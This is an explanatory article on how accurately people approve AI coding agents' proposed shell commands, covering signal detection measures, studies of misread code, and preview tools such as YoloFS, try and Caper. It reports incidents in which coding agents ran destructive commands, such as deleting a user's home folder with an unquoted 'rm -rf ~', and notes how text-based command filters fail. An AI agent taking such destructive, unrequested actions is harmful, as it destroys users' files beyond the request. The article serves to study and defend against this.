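# How accurately people judge an AI agent's proposed actions: by reading code and commands, or by their consequences

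## What a person approving an agent's action has to decide

An AI agent carries out a task for someone by operating other software. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term for systems that combine such a model with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. A tool may be a file editor, an email account, or a shell, which runs typed commands.

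The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names one tool and gives the exact arguments for it. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the call and returns the result to the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as the agent loop, and a single session may repeat it hundreds of times. Before running some calls, most harnesses show the user an approval prompt, a message that asks them to allow or deny the call.

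For many agents, the approval prompt is the main safeguard against a harmful action, so it matters how accurately people answer it. It also matters whether they see the command itself or a description of what it will do.

### One request and three steps

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to get some failing tests to pass and to clear out the files that old test runs left behind. The agent edits the code and needs to check the result. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by Anthropic, the programmer sees a box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a widely used shell). The box holds a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command, `npm test`, then the question whether to proceed. The programmer can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, say yes and switch to an automatic mode, or say no. The programmer says yes and the tests pass. A minute later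 the agent proposes this:

`find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

Harnesses request approval for only some actions. Claude Code runs commands that it recognises as read-only without a prompt. These normally include a plain `find`, but adding `-delete` triggers a prompt. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval policy that determines when it must request approval, for instance before it leaves its sandbox (the restricted area in which it works) or uses the network. Actions may also be reviewed without a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic classifier would review tool calls in new sessions on several of its plans, partly because users approve 97% of the prompts they see. People still get prompts after the classifier has blocked three calls in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that they review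 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

To answer the second box well, the programmer has to do three things.

The person approving a command has to read it and work out what it does. For example, `find . -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete` deletes every file in the current folder and its subfolders whose name ends in `.log` and which nobody has changed for more than thirty days. To understand this, the reader needs to know that the dot means "the current folder", that `find` searches subfolders by default, and that `-delete` does not move files to a recycle bin.

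The programmer next has to consider the action's effects in this particular situation, meaning what it actually changes or sends, whether or not anyone sees it. The same line deletes different files in different folders, so the programmer needs to know which folder is the current one and which files match, and neither fact is in the text. Suppose 340 files match. Old test runs left 338 of them, and the other two are payment records that the company's billing program stores as `.log` files and that have no backup.

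Some effects are harder to trace. A command can set something up to run at the next install or startup, and an action's effect can depend on what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to send a file to an approved recipient. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but several steps earlier the agent built the file from data that the user had said must never be sent out.

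The programmer then has to decide whether the effects are acceptable given the request. The programmer asked the agent to delete the 338 leftovers, but deleting the payment records is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if it looks helpful. Skill with the shell doesn't help with this decision. The programmer needs to know what the request was meant to cover, what the two files are worth and whether anyone could recover them.

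At least one automatic reviewer is designed around much the same division. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model decides whether a coding agent's command may stand, based on the raw command, a report of its effects, the user's task and the session history. A person at an ordinary approval prompt sees the command, remembers the task more or less well, and has to work out the effects.

A mistake at one step carries into the next. A programmer who thinks the dot means the folder of test results will work out the wrong list of files, and may then make a sensible decision about the wrong files. The final yes or no doesn't show which step went wrong. Someone who approves the deletion may have misread the command, read it correctly but not thought of the billing program, known about the payment records and not minded, or not looked at all. So a count of wrong approvals alone gives little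 guidance on how to prevent them.

### Judging the text or judging the consequence

Syntax-level judgement means deciding from the raw text of a command, code or tool arguments, which leaves all three steps to the person. Consequence-level judgement means deciding from a statement or display of what the action will change, send, spend or delete. For the command above, such a statement might read "Permanently delete 340 files, including 2 payment records that have no backup." The person then only has to decide whether the action is acceptable, because somebody or something else has done the reading and worked out the effects. Any mistakes in those two steps carry over into the person's decision.

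A prompt written in plain English does not necessarily describe an action's consequences. "Run the test suite" gives the purpose of a command but not which files or databases it will touch. To find that out, a person still has to read the command or code itself. Zhong and colleagues observe that approval prompts generally show commands rather than their effects on files. Hossain and colleagues add that a conventional prompt describes only part of the pending action, and omits both what the user originally allowed and how earlier steps affect the current one.

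The hypothesis being tested is that people are better at deciding whether a known effect is acceptable than at reading commands and working out their effects. If so, a prompt that reliably explained the commands and their effects should make people's approvals more accurate. The hypothesis is plausible because reading shell commands is a specialist skill and tracing their effects takes time and facts that are not on the screen, whereas the person who made the request usually knows best what it was for.

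Describing an action's consequences, instead of showing the code or command, may not help people judge it more accurately. Experienced programmers may already read commands so well that a description adds little. Requests are often vague, and a user who learns that an action will delete two old payment records may not know whether anyone needs them. A person who has stopped paying attention can also approve a clear description as easily as an obscure command.

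### Measuring how well a reviewer decides

A reviewer can make a mistake by approving a harmful action or denying a harmless one. The unsafe approval rate measures the first mistake as the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that the reviewer approves. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted proposals that the reviewer approves, so it falls as the reviewer wrongly denies more of them.

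The unsafe approval rate is only informative alongside the legitimate approval rate. A reviewer who denies everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero, but also a legitimate approval rate of zero, which makes the agent useless. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface can lower unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar problem in memory research. If someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw this one" to every face, they may have an excellent memory, or no memory at all and a habit of saying yes. Telling which requires including new faces in the test. Likewise, a test that shows people only dangerous commands can't distinguish those who recognize danger from those who deny everything.

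Even with both rates, a comparison can be hard to interpret. If a new prompt lowers the rate of unsafe approvals by ten percentage points and the rate of legitimate approvals by five, people may have become better at spotting danger or just more cautious about everything. Signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology, can separate these two effects. It applies to any task in which someone must tell two kinds of thing apart on uncertain evidence, such as X-rays of ill and healthy patients or sound and faulty goods on a production line.

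Applied to approvals, it starts from two rates:

- the hit rate H, the share of dangerous items that the reviewer denies
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless items that the reviewer denies

H is therefore 1 minus the unsafe approval rate, and F is 1 minus the legitimate approval rate. The theory supposes that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous proposals arouse more of it on average, but the amount varies from one item to the next, so that some harmless commands look worse than some dangerous ones. The reviewer denies whatever goes over a certain threshold. How often that leads to error depends on how far apart the two kinds of item lie on the scale of suspicion, and on where the reviewer has put the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for each:

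d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; about 84% of it lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is roughly 1. The first measure, d′ (say "d-prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity: the distance between the average dangerous item and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, is the criterion, the reviewer's general leaning towards approving or denying. It is 0 when the threshold sits midway between the two averages. Because "detecting" something here means denying it, a negative c is a leaning towards denial and a positive c a leaning towards approval. (Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which turns this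 round.)

Two hypothetical reviewers, Ana and Ben, each see the same 100 dangerous and 100 harmless proposals. Ana denies 77 of the dangerous ones and 23 of the harmless ones. Ben denies 50 of the dangerous ones and 7 of the harmless ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Unsafe approval rate | 23% | 50% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 77% | 93% |
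| z(H) | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| z(F) | −0.74 | −1.48 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling dangerous proposals from harmless ones, but Ben needs to be more suspicious before he says no, so he lets through more than twice as many dangerous proposals. If he became stricter without learning anything new about commands, he would match Ana's 77 and 23.

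A prompt that states the consequence might reduce unsafe approvals because people understand what they are approving, which would raise d′. It might also reduce them because the word "permanently" frightens people into denying more actions, safe or unsafe, which would lower c. Only the rise in d′ would support the hypothesis.

The criterion, c, still matters, but it has no single right value. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) explains in its short account of the theory that people can move their criterion according to how good or bad each outcome would be for them. If a wrong approval destroys the payment records and a wrong denial wastes a minute, it is reasonable to deny many harmless commands.

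The formulas assume that both kinds of item produce bell-shaped distributions of suspicion with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is particularly doubtful. Checking it requires people to rate how dangerous each item seems, because yes-or-no answers don't provide enough information. If the assumption fails, d′ changes when the criterion changes, so the two are no longer cleanly separated. Small samples also cause a practical problem, because a reviewer who denies six out of six dangerous items has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One common repair adds 0.5 to the number of denials and 1 to the number of items, for both dangerous and harmless items, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

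Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are dangerous. It does not appear in either formula, because H is a share of the dangerous items only and F a share of the harmless ones only. It does affect the simplest measure, the percentage of correct answers. Ana and Ben saw equal numbers of dangerous and harmless items, and on that mixture Ana is right 77% of the time and Ben 71.5%. If they reviewed 1,000 requests of which only 10 were dangerous, and their H and F stayed the same, Ana would still be right 77% of the time, but Ben would be right about 93% of the time. Ben would deny about 69 harmless requests, compared with about 228 for Ana, but would approve five of the ten dangerous ones, compared with two or three for Ana.

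## Reading commands and code, and how often it finds the harm

A person can understand what a piece of code does at each step, such as which value goes into which variable, which line runs next, and what the program prints or deletes. They can also understand what the code is for. Either kind of understanding is possible without the other. For example, someone may know that a script clears out old builds but not which folders it deletes. A person approving a command needs both, because they have to follow the steps to predict its effects and know its purpose to compare it with the request.

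Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, define tracing as running a program step by step in one's head on particular inputs. They use "comprehension" for more abstract questions, such as what a function returns for any input. Earlier research they review suggests that comprehension depends partly on tracing. Students who traced programs correctly did better on comprehension questions, and expert programmers went back to tracing when they did not recognize a pattern in the code.

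An experienced programmer who sees `npm test` for the hundredth time probably doesn't trace what it runs. They recognise the command and move on, which is quick and nearly always right. This habit fails when a command looks like a familiar one but does something else.

### Keeping track of values

Tracing is hard largely because the reader has to remember things. Take these four lines of shell:

```
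D=build
T=$D/tmp
D=.
rm -r "$T" "$D/old"
```

The first line sets the variable `D` to `build`. The second sets `T` to `build/tmp`, and `T` keeps that value even when `D` changes. The third line changes `D` to a dot, the current folder. The last line therefore deletes `build/tmp` and `./old`. A reader who has forgotten the third line expects it to delete `build/old` instead of `./old`, and a reader who thinks that `T` changes along with `D` expects it to delete `./tmp` instead of `build/tmp`.

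Crichton and colleagues measured how much of this people can hold in working memory, the short-term store used while thinking. They recruited 15 people online for each of four experiments, checked that they could trace simple Python programs, and told them not to use pen and paper. In the simplest experiment, participants saw ten variables and their values, each for two seconds, and then had to recall all ten values. They remembered about seven on average, though individuals varied widely.

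The next experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an eleven-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable from earlier ones, and the trial stopped at the first wrong answer. People reached line 7.9 on average. Crichton and colleagues found that 53 of the 101 wrong answers could have come from mixing up two variables, while the other 48 looked like slips in calculation. The mix-ups typically came at line 7 and the slips at line 3 or 4. This way of sorting errors may explain part of that gap, because a mix-up can produce many more wrong numbers when someone is remembering nine values than when they are remembering two.

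In the other two experiments, participants could view any part of the program but saw only the part they had selected. With plain lists of instructions, they read from top to bottom in about half the attempts. In the rest, they started at the last line and worked backwards to whatever it depended on. Working backwards is a natural way to read a deletion, where the reader finds the `rm` and then looks up what `$T` stands for. But it made participants return to the same lines more often, which Crichton and colleagues take as a sign of forgetting. The difference disappeared when the programs consisted of separate functions.

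Seven values is roughly the limit on what people can track just by looking. A careful reviewer at an approval prompt may manage more by scrolling up and making notes. The test programs were also easier than real commands in that they contained only whole numbers, and no variable changed once it had a value. An agent's commands mostly change things in place, such as files or databases. Crichton and colleagues suspect that such changes put a different and perhaps heavier load on memory, but they did not test this.

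### Small patterns that people misread

People also misread code that is too short to strain anyone's memory. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest pieces of code that cause confusion, which they call atoms of confusion. They count a person as confused when the output the person expects from the code differs from the output the computer produces.

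They collected 19 candidate patterns from the winners of a contest for the most obscure program in C, a widely used programming language. For each pattern, they wrote pairs of programs, about four lines long, that did the same thing. One program in each pair contained the pattern, and the other spelled it out in plainer code. Each of the 73 participants read 84 of these programs and wrote down what each program would print.

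Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more errors than their plain versions. Gopstein and colleagues report that the gap in correct answers for those fifteen ranged from 10 to 60 percentage points. The largest gap came from the number `013`. In C, a leading zero means the number is in base 8, so `013` is eleven, which most people do not expect. Both versions in each pair behaved identically, so the extra errors came from how the code was written.

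A follow-up experiment with 43 people used four whole programs from the contest, with the formatting tidied up. People who read a version without the atoms were five times as likely to get the entire output right, and gave up a quarter as often. These programs were written as puzzles, so the effect may not be as large in ordinary code. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found that the atoms are common, with about one every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel.

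Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment in another language with 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. Across 14 patterns, the students got 145 of 390 answers wrong (37%) when the pattern was present and 55 of 410 (13%) when it was not. (The paper's running text gives smaller totals, which come to almost the same percentages.) In a separate task, students saw both versions side by side and said which they found more confusing. Some of the results:

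| Pattern | Wrong with the pattern | Wrong without it | Found the version with the pattern more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using "and" or "or" to control whether the next part runs | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 | 20 of 36 |
| A number with a leading zero | 16 of 20 | 10 of 22 | 5 of 18 |
| Converting a number to another type | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 | 8 of 28 |
| No braces and no indentation to mark a block | 17 of 33 | 0 of 26 | 20 of 35 |
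| No braces around a block | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 | 28 of 30 |
| A variable where a fixed number would do | 0 of 30 | 0 of 27 | 10 of 36 |

According to the paper's summary, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes with the seven patterns that had a significant effect. These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when errors are common. The 56 comes from comparing 17 errors in 33 answers with none in 26, and its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 999. The overall percentages are a better guide, and by that measure the patterns made errors a little under three times as frequent.

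For approvals, the last column matters as much as the error rates. Nearly everyone noticed that missing braces were confusing. Most people got the leading zero wrong, but only 5 of 18 found the version with the zero more confusing, while 8 picked the plain version and 3 found both confusing. Langhout and Aniche also report that students answered one of the leading-zero questions quite fast. A reader who feels no confusion has no reason to slow down or ask for help, so "stop if the command looks confusing" is weak advice. Time is a poor guide too, since Langhout and Aniche describe an earlier experiment with 220 professional programmers in which the time people took to understand code was unrelated to how many errors they made.

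Shell commands have close relatives of these patterns. In a shell, `a && b` runs `b` only if `a` succeeds, `a || b` runs `b` only if `a` fails, and `a; b` runs `b` regardless. Compare two proposals:

`cd build && rm -rf *`

`cd build; rm -rf *`

Both versions move into the folder `build` and delete the files there (`*` matches every name that doesn't begin with a dot). If `build` doesn't exist, the first version stops, but the second deletes the files in whatever folder the shell was already in. None of these experiments used shell commands, so the rate of 22 wrong answers out of 27 can't be assumed to apply to them. People who work in a shell every day see `&&` far more often than Java students see its equivalent, but many people who now approve agents' commands don't work in a shell every day.

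Most of these participants were students, which leaves open how well professionals would do. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine professional C++ programmers and five students as they each worked through eight snippets, to find out why people misread code. The group was too small to give reliable error rates for professionals. Some participants did not know the construct, some knew it but were mistaken about what it does, and some lost concentration. The interviews also showed that people sometimes gave the right output without understanding the code, and that many wrong answers came from parts of the snippet other than the pattern being tested. The error rates in the earlier experiments therefore measure how well people handle a whole snippet, and are a less exact measure of how often they misread the pattern in it.

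Still, the general result has held up in other settings. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites work finding that atoms made Python code harder to understand and increased visual effort. In *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, an eye-tracking study, readers spent 38.6% less time on the relevant part of a program when its order of operations was clearer.

The same figures are also some evidence in favour of reading. Students, most of them new to university, read the plain versions correctly 87% of the time without running anything or looking anything up. Much of the difficulty in the other versions came from avoidable notation. An agent that wrote its commands in the plainest form would make them easier to judge, even if the prompt didn't describe their consequences.

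### A folder named ~

One character can be enough to hide the harm. Suppose that a project contains a stray folder whose name is a single tilde, and an agent proposes to remove it:

`rm -rf ~`

The shell splits `rm -rf ~` into words at the spaces. The first word, `rm`, is the program that deletes files. The hyphen introduces two options. With `r`, `rm` deletes folders along with everything inside them, and with `f`, it does so without a confirmation prompt. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces an unquoted tilde at the start of a word with the path of the user's home folder, which holds their documents, settings and keys. For a user called Ana, `rm` receives `/home/ana` and deletes that folder.

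Small changes to the text give very different results:

| Command | What `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | `/home/ana` | Ana's home folder |
| `rm -rf "~"` | `~` | The stray folder |
| `rm -rf ./~` | `./~` | The stray folder |
| `rm -rf ~/old` | `/home/ana/old` | The folder `old` in Ana's home folder |
| `rm -rf ~ /old` | `/home/ana` and `/old` | Ana's home folder, and a folder at the top of the disk |

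The quotation marks in the second row matter because a tilde inside single or double quotes does not expand. *SC2088*, a warning from the shell script checker ShellCheck, explains this rule for people who make the opposite error: they write `"~/Desktop"` and expect the tilde to mean their home folder. So a reader has to know both the rule and which of the two meanings the writer wanted.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`, later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, and deleted the user's home folder. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an unescaped tilde led to the loss of a home folder, and in another, a command with badly formed quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

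A person who understands the purpose but skips the steps is especially likely to approve this command. The agent means to delete a folder called `~`, and the command contains `~`, so the two appear to match. An English description such as "Remove the stray ~ folder" would accurately state the intention but make the mistake harder to see.

People make the same error when they type the command themselves. In *Becoming Homeless*, Hansen describes finding an accidental folder named `~` and typing `rm -r ~` to delete it. Because Hansen had left out the `f`, `rm` prompted for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file, `.ssh/config`. Hansen realized the mistake on seeing the name, since that file belongs in a home folder, but a listing of the home folder already came back empty. Hansen had a weekly backup. With `-rf`, as agents usually write it, the prompt would not have appeared.

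Sometimes a harmful command contains no trick, and the reader only has to read to the end to find the harm. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of an incident in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets look like ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the home folder.

Harmless commands can be much harder to read than any of these. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, after a user had asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. The proposed command is about 160 characters long. It tells the shell to stop at any error, checks that the file exists, prints a message and exits if it doesn't, makes the replacement, searches the file for both words, and ends with `|| true` so that an unsuccessful search doesn't count as a failure. Only one part of it changes the file:

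`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

To approve this properly, the user has to make sure everything else is harmless. The prompt also includes an option to turn off approval requests for `sed -i`, the command for editing a file in place. A user who chose it would be deciding about future edits to other files based on this one.

### From a misreading to a wrong approval

The atom experiments measured how often people misread code. Participants didn't have to find anything dangerous, so a 37% error rate doesn't mean that reviewers would miss 37% of harmful commands. Many misreadings don't change the decision. Someone who thinks a clean-up command deletes 12 temporary files when it deletes 15 will approve it either way. Other misreadings make a harmless command look dangerous. Someone who knows that `~` means the home directory, but not that quotation marks prevent this, would refuse `rm -rf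 "~"`.

In the worst case, every misreading would lead to the wrong decision. A reviewer who misread 13% of commands, the rate for the plain Java snippets, and judged the rest correctly would then deny 87% of the dangerous commands and 13% of the harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.25. If they misread 37%, they would deny 63% of the dangerous commands and 37% of the harmless ones, and d′ would fall to about 0.66. Misreading would reduce real reviewers' sensitivity by less than this, because many misreadings don't change the verdict, but these reviewers would also start from a lower sensitivity, because people misjudge commands that they have read correctly.

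The loss of accuracy may also fall mainly on dangerous commands. Mistaking a tilde for a folder name makes a dangerous command look safe, but doesn't make safe commands look dangerous. If that misreading raises the share of dangerous commands a reviewer approves from 13% to 37%, and the reviewer still denies 13% of the harmless ones, d′ falls to about 1.46 and the criterion rises from 0 to 0.40. By this measure the reviewer has become more lenient, even though only the way the commands are written has changed.

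The experiments differ from an approval prompt in ways that could make a reviewer either less or more accurate than the students. The students knew their task was to work out the output, and they had no deadline, whereas someone interrupted during other work will often give a command less thought. But a reviewer can look up an option or ask the agent to explain itself. If the command deletes something, though, a reviewer can't safely "just run the code to find out", as one of Langhout and Aniche's students suggested when unsure about a line of Java, because whether to run it is what the reviewer has to decide.

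Real incidents confirm that harmful commands get past human review. Zhong and colleagues count user review among the causes in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched prompts off or otherwise let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough (some reports fall into both groups). In one report, the user approved an `rm -rf` on important files several times without reading the prompts. People rarely complain publicly about incidents that a reviewer prevented, so nobody can calculate from these reports what share of harmful commands people catch. In these reports, harmful commands seem to have gone unread more often than they were read and misunderstood.

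### Understanding code that an agent has written

A reviewer who has been following an agent's work may already know the project, which gives them an advantage over someone who sees a command without that context. Whether they know it depends on how much they take in while the agent works. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board.

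Half the students worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly and showed each change for them to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Afterwards, everyone answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Half the questions asked what the code contained. The rest asked what a snippet was for, or how a given change to it would affect the website.

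The students with the agent finished sooner and their games met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is a large difference by the usual conventions in psychology. They had seen a before-and-after comparison of every change and a summary of what the agent had done, but seeing these did not give them the understanding that the other group got from writing code. How well a student's game worked was also a poor guide to how well the student understood it.

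The gap appeared on three of the four types of question, but not on the one that asked what would happen if a snippet changed. That type is the closest to an approval, since the person sees a piece of code and has to predict the effect of changing it. The students who had used the agent seem to have known less about their own project, but they were not clearly worse at predicting the effect of a change when they could see the relevant lines. At an approval prompt, though, the relevant lines are often elsewhere in the project, and the reviewer has to know that they exist.

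Balepur and colleagues also compared students by how they had handled the agent's changes:

| How the student handled changes | Students | Average score on the questions | Average score on an earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Edited or rejected the changes | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
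| Accepted the changes file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

The same student can appear in more than one row. Students who accepted changes automatically got about two fewer of the twelve questions right than those who reviewed changes file by file. This is weak evidence that careful review builds understanding, because the groups have only six and seven students and the careful reviewers had also done better on the skills quiz before they used the agent. People who already know more about code may be more willing to look at it. Balepur and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and note that even the file-by-file group scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

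Prior skill had a clearer effect. In both groups, students who did well on the quiz understood their finished code better. With the agent, skill no longer predicted the quality of the first version of the game, because nearly everyone's was good. A poor first version therefore no longer showed which students lacked skill, and those least able to read the agent's code had working programs to review.

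## What the text of a command leaves out

A reviewer can read every character of a command correctly and still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes:

`make clean && make`

`make` is a program that runs named jobs, and a file in the project, the Makefile, lists the commands for each job. `make clean` runs the commands listed under "clean". In one project, they delete `build/`, which the second half of the command creates again. In another, they delete `src/` and `.git/`, the source code and its recorded history. The command is identical in both projects, so even someone who knows the shell well can't tell from the command alone which directories it will delete.

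Many everyday commands run code that their text doesn't show. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests. Zhong and colleagues mention `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script that could contain anything, and `cargo build`, which also runs scripts supplied with the libraries a program uses. One of those scripts could read the user's private login key while the approval prompt shows only a routine build. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, a rule that also covers scripts written after it was set.

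The effect can also depend on how someone starts a script. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a one-line script, `delete.sh`, that is supposed to empty the folder it sits in:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

Here `$0` is the script's path as the user typed it, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and everything after it, which should leave the folder. This works for `sh ./delete.sh`. With `sh delete.sh` there is no slash, so the script tries to enter a folder called `delete.sh` and fails. That leaves nothing in front of `/*`, and `rm` deletes everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete. A reviewer who approved the script when the agent wrote it and sees a prompt for `sh delete.sh` an hour later would have to remember the line and work out what it does when the path has no slash.

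### Two cases with the same text

The limit on what reading can achieve follows from the definitions of the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Suppose a test contains n dangerous commands, and each has a harmless twin with exactly the same visible text. Let p(x) be the probability that a reviewer denies a command on seeing the text x. Since both twins show the same text, p(x) is the same for both. H is the average of p(x) over the dangerous commands and F is the average over the twins, so they are averages of the same numbers:

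H = (p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)) / n = F

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0

This is true of any reader, whether a beginner, an expert or a machine, though a small test may show differences by chance. Stricter reviewers deny more of the dangerous commands, but they deny the harmless twins just as often, so they differ from lenient reviewers only in their threshold for denying a command.

The argument holds only if "visible text" includes everything the reviewer knows about the case, because someone who read the Makefile yesterday can tell the two projects apart. A reviewer can also open the Makefile before answering, but then must trace more code, possibly through several files. If the command starts a compiled program, there may be no readable code.

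Real requests include both dangerous commands that show their harm in the text, as `rm -rf ~` does, and dangerous commands that look exactly like ordinary builds. Suppose that 60 of 100 dangerous commands are the first kind and 40 are the second. Someone who reads commands perfectly and denies every one that looks harmful would still approve those 40, an unsafe approval rate of 40%. They could lower that rate only by denying commands that look like ordinary builds, and more practice in reading commands would not change this. If one such command in a thousand is harmful, preventing it would mean wrongly denying the other 999, and most people would sensibly approve them all.

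### Hidden effects in public reports

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give some idea of how this happens in ordinary use. They date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) come from GitHub issues, where users report problems with software, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe harm that happened, 49 describe an attack that someone demonstrated, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

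To classify the causes, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. The harness was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review in 105. Six of those 105 involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt.

The 31 reports of uninformative prompts include both commands that hid their effects and long one-line commands whose effects were in the text but hard to work out. In the 80 reports with automatic approval, a clearer prompt could have helped only if it had persuaded users to keep prompts switched on. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. That is plausible, but a collection of complaints can't establish it.

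Software that judges commands by their text has similar trouble. Many harnesses use filters, which compare a command with a list of patterns and allow it, block it or prompt the user. In 52 of the reports, a filter failed because it checked the command's wording and not its effect. A filter meant to prevent deletion has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file.

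Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user was able to recover from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss, either total or partial. Most users noticed the harm at once, but by then the command had run.

### Holding changes back for review

One way around the problem is to let the command run but keep its changes provisional, as Zhong and colleagues do with their file system, YoloFS. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. It records deletions and renamings in a log. The agent sees the files as though the changes had taken effect, so it can keep working. At the end, the user sees a list of the files added, modified, deleted or renamed during the session. The user then commits or discards the changes, and the agent can't commit them.

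Reading a file needs different treatment, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. YoloFS therefore stops a program before it opens a protected file, such as the private login key `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, and asks the user whether to allow the read. The prompt is about access to that file, whichever command caused it.

YoloFS also gives the agent a list of changes after each command and lets it go back to an earlier state. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a code formatter, also did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects, and in the eleventh it decompiled the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them. For example, one script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted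 the original, and the agent took the deletion for a normal part of deployment.

In those three cases the changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them. Whether a user would have done so is unknown, because a program stood in for the user throughout the test.

Lamprou and colleagues' tool, `try`, does something similar for a single command typed by a person. `try -n find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` lists the files the command would delete, then discards the changes. Without the `-n`, `try` shows the list and lets the person choose whether to apply the changes. Some commands have a built-in preview, often called a dry run, but `find` does not. Built-in previews can also be incomplete. When Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the previews of five commands, they found that the preview in `rsync`, a program for copying files, left some effects out of its log file.

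There is little evidence yet on how well people judge such lists. Lamprou and colleagues relay informal reports that users often discard changes when a command has written outside the expected folder or changed more files than expected. In one example, `chmod +x *` made every file in the folder executable. Nobody counted the harmful changes that users applied anyway. The lists can be long enough to overwhelm people, so an add-on uses a language model to summarise them, but the summaries may be wrong. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) shows file changes line by line while someone writes a script. All seven people who tried it found it helpful, but the study did not measure their accuracy.

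### A trial run before each decision

Caper, the automatic reviewer that *Shall We Approve?* introduces, looks at the effects of each command before the agent can go on. It works in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment that holds the project's files and has no network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system in order to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. This works even for compiled programs whose code nobody can read.
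3. It reduces the record to a short effects report that lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, output, and reads of passwords and other protected data. For small text files it includes the lines that changed.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the history of the session, the command and the effects report, and decides whether to allow or block.
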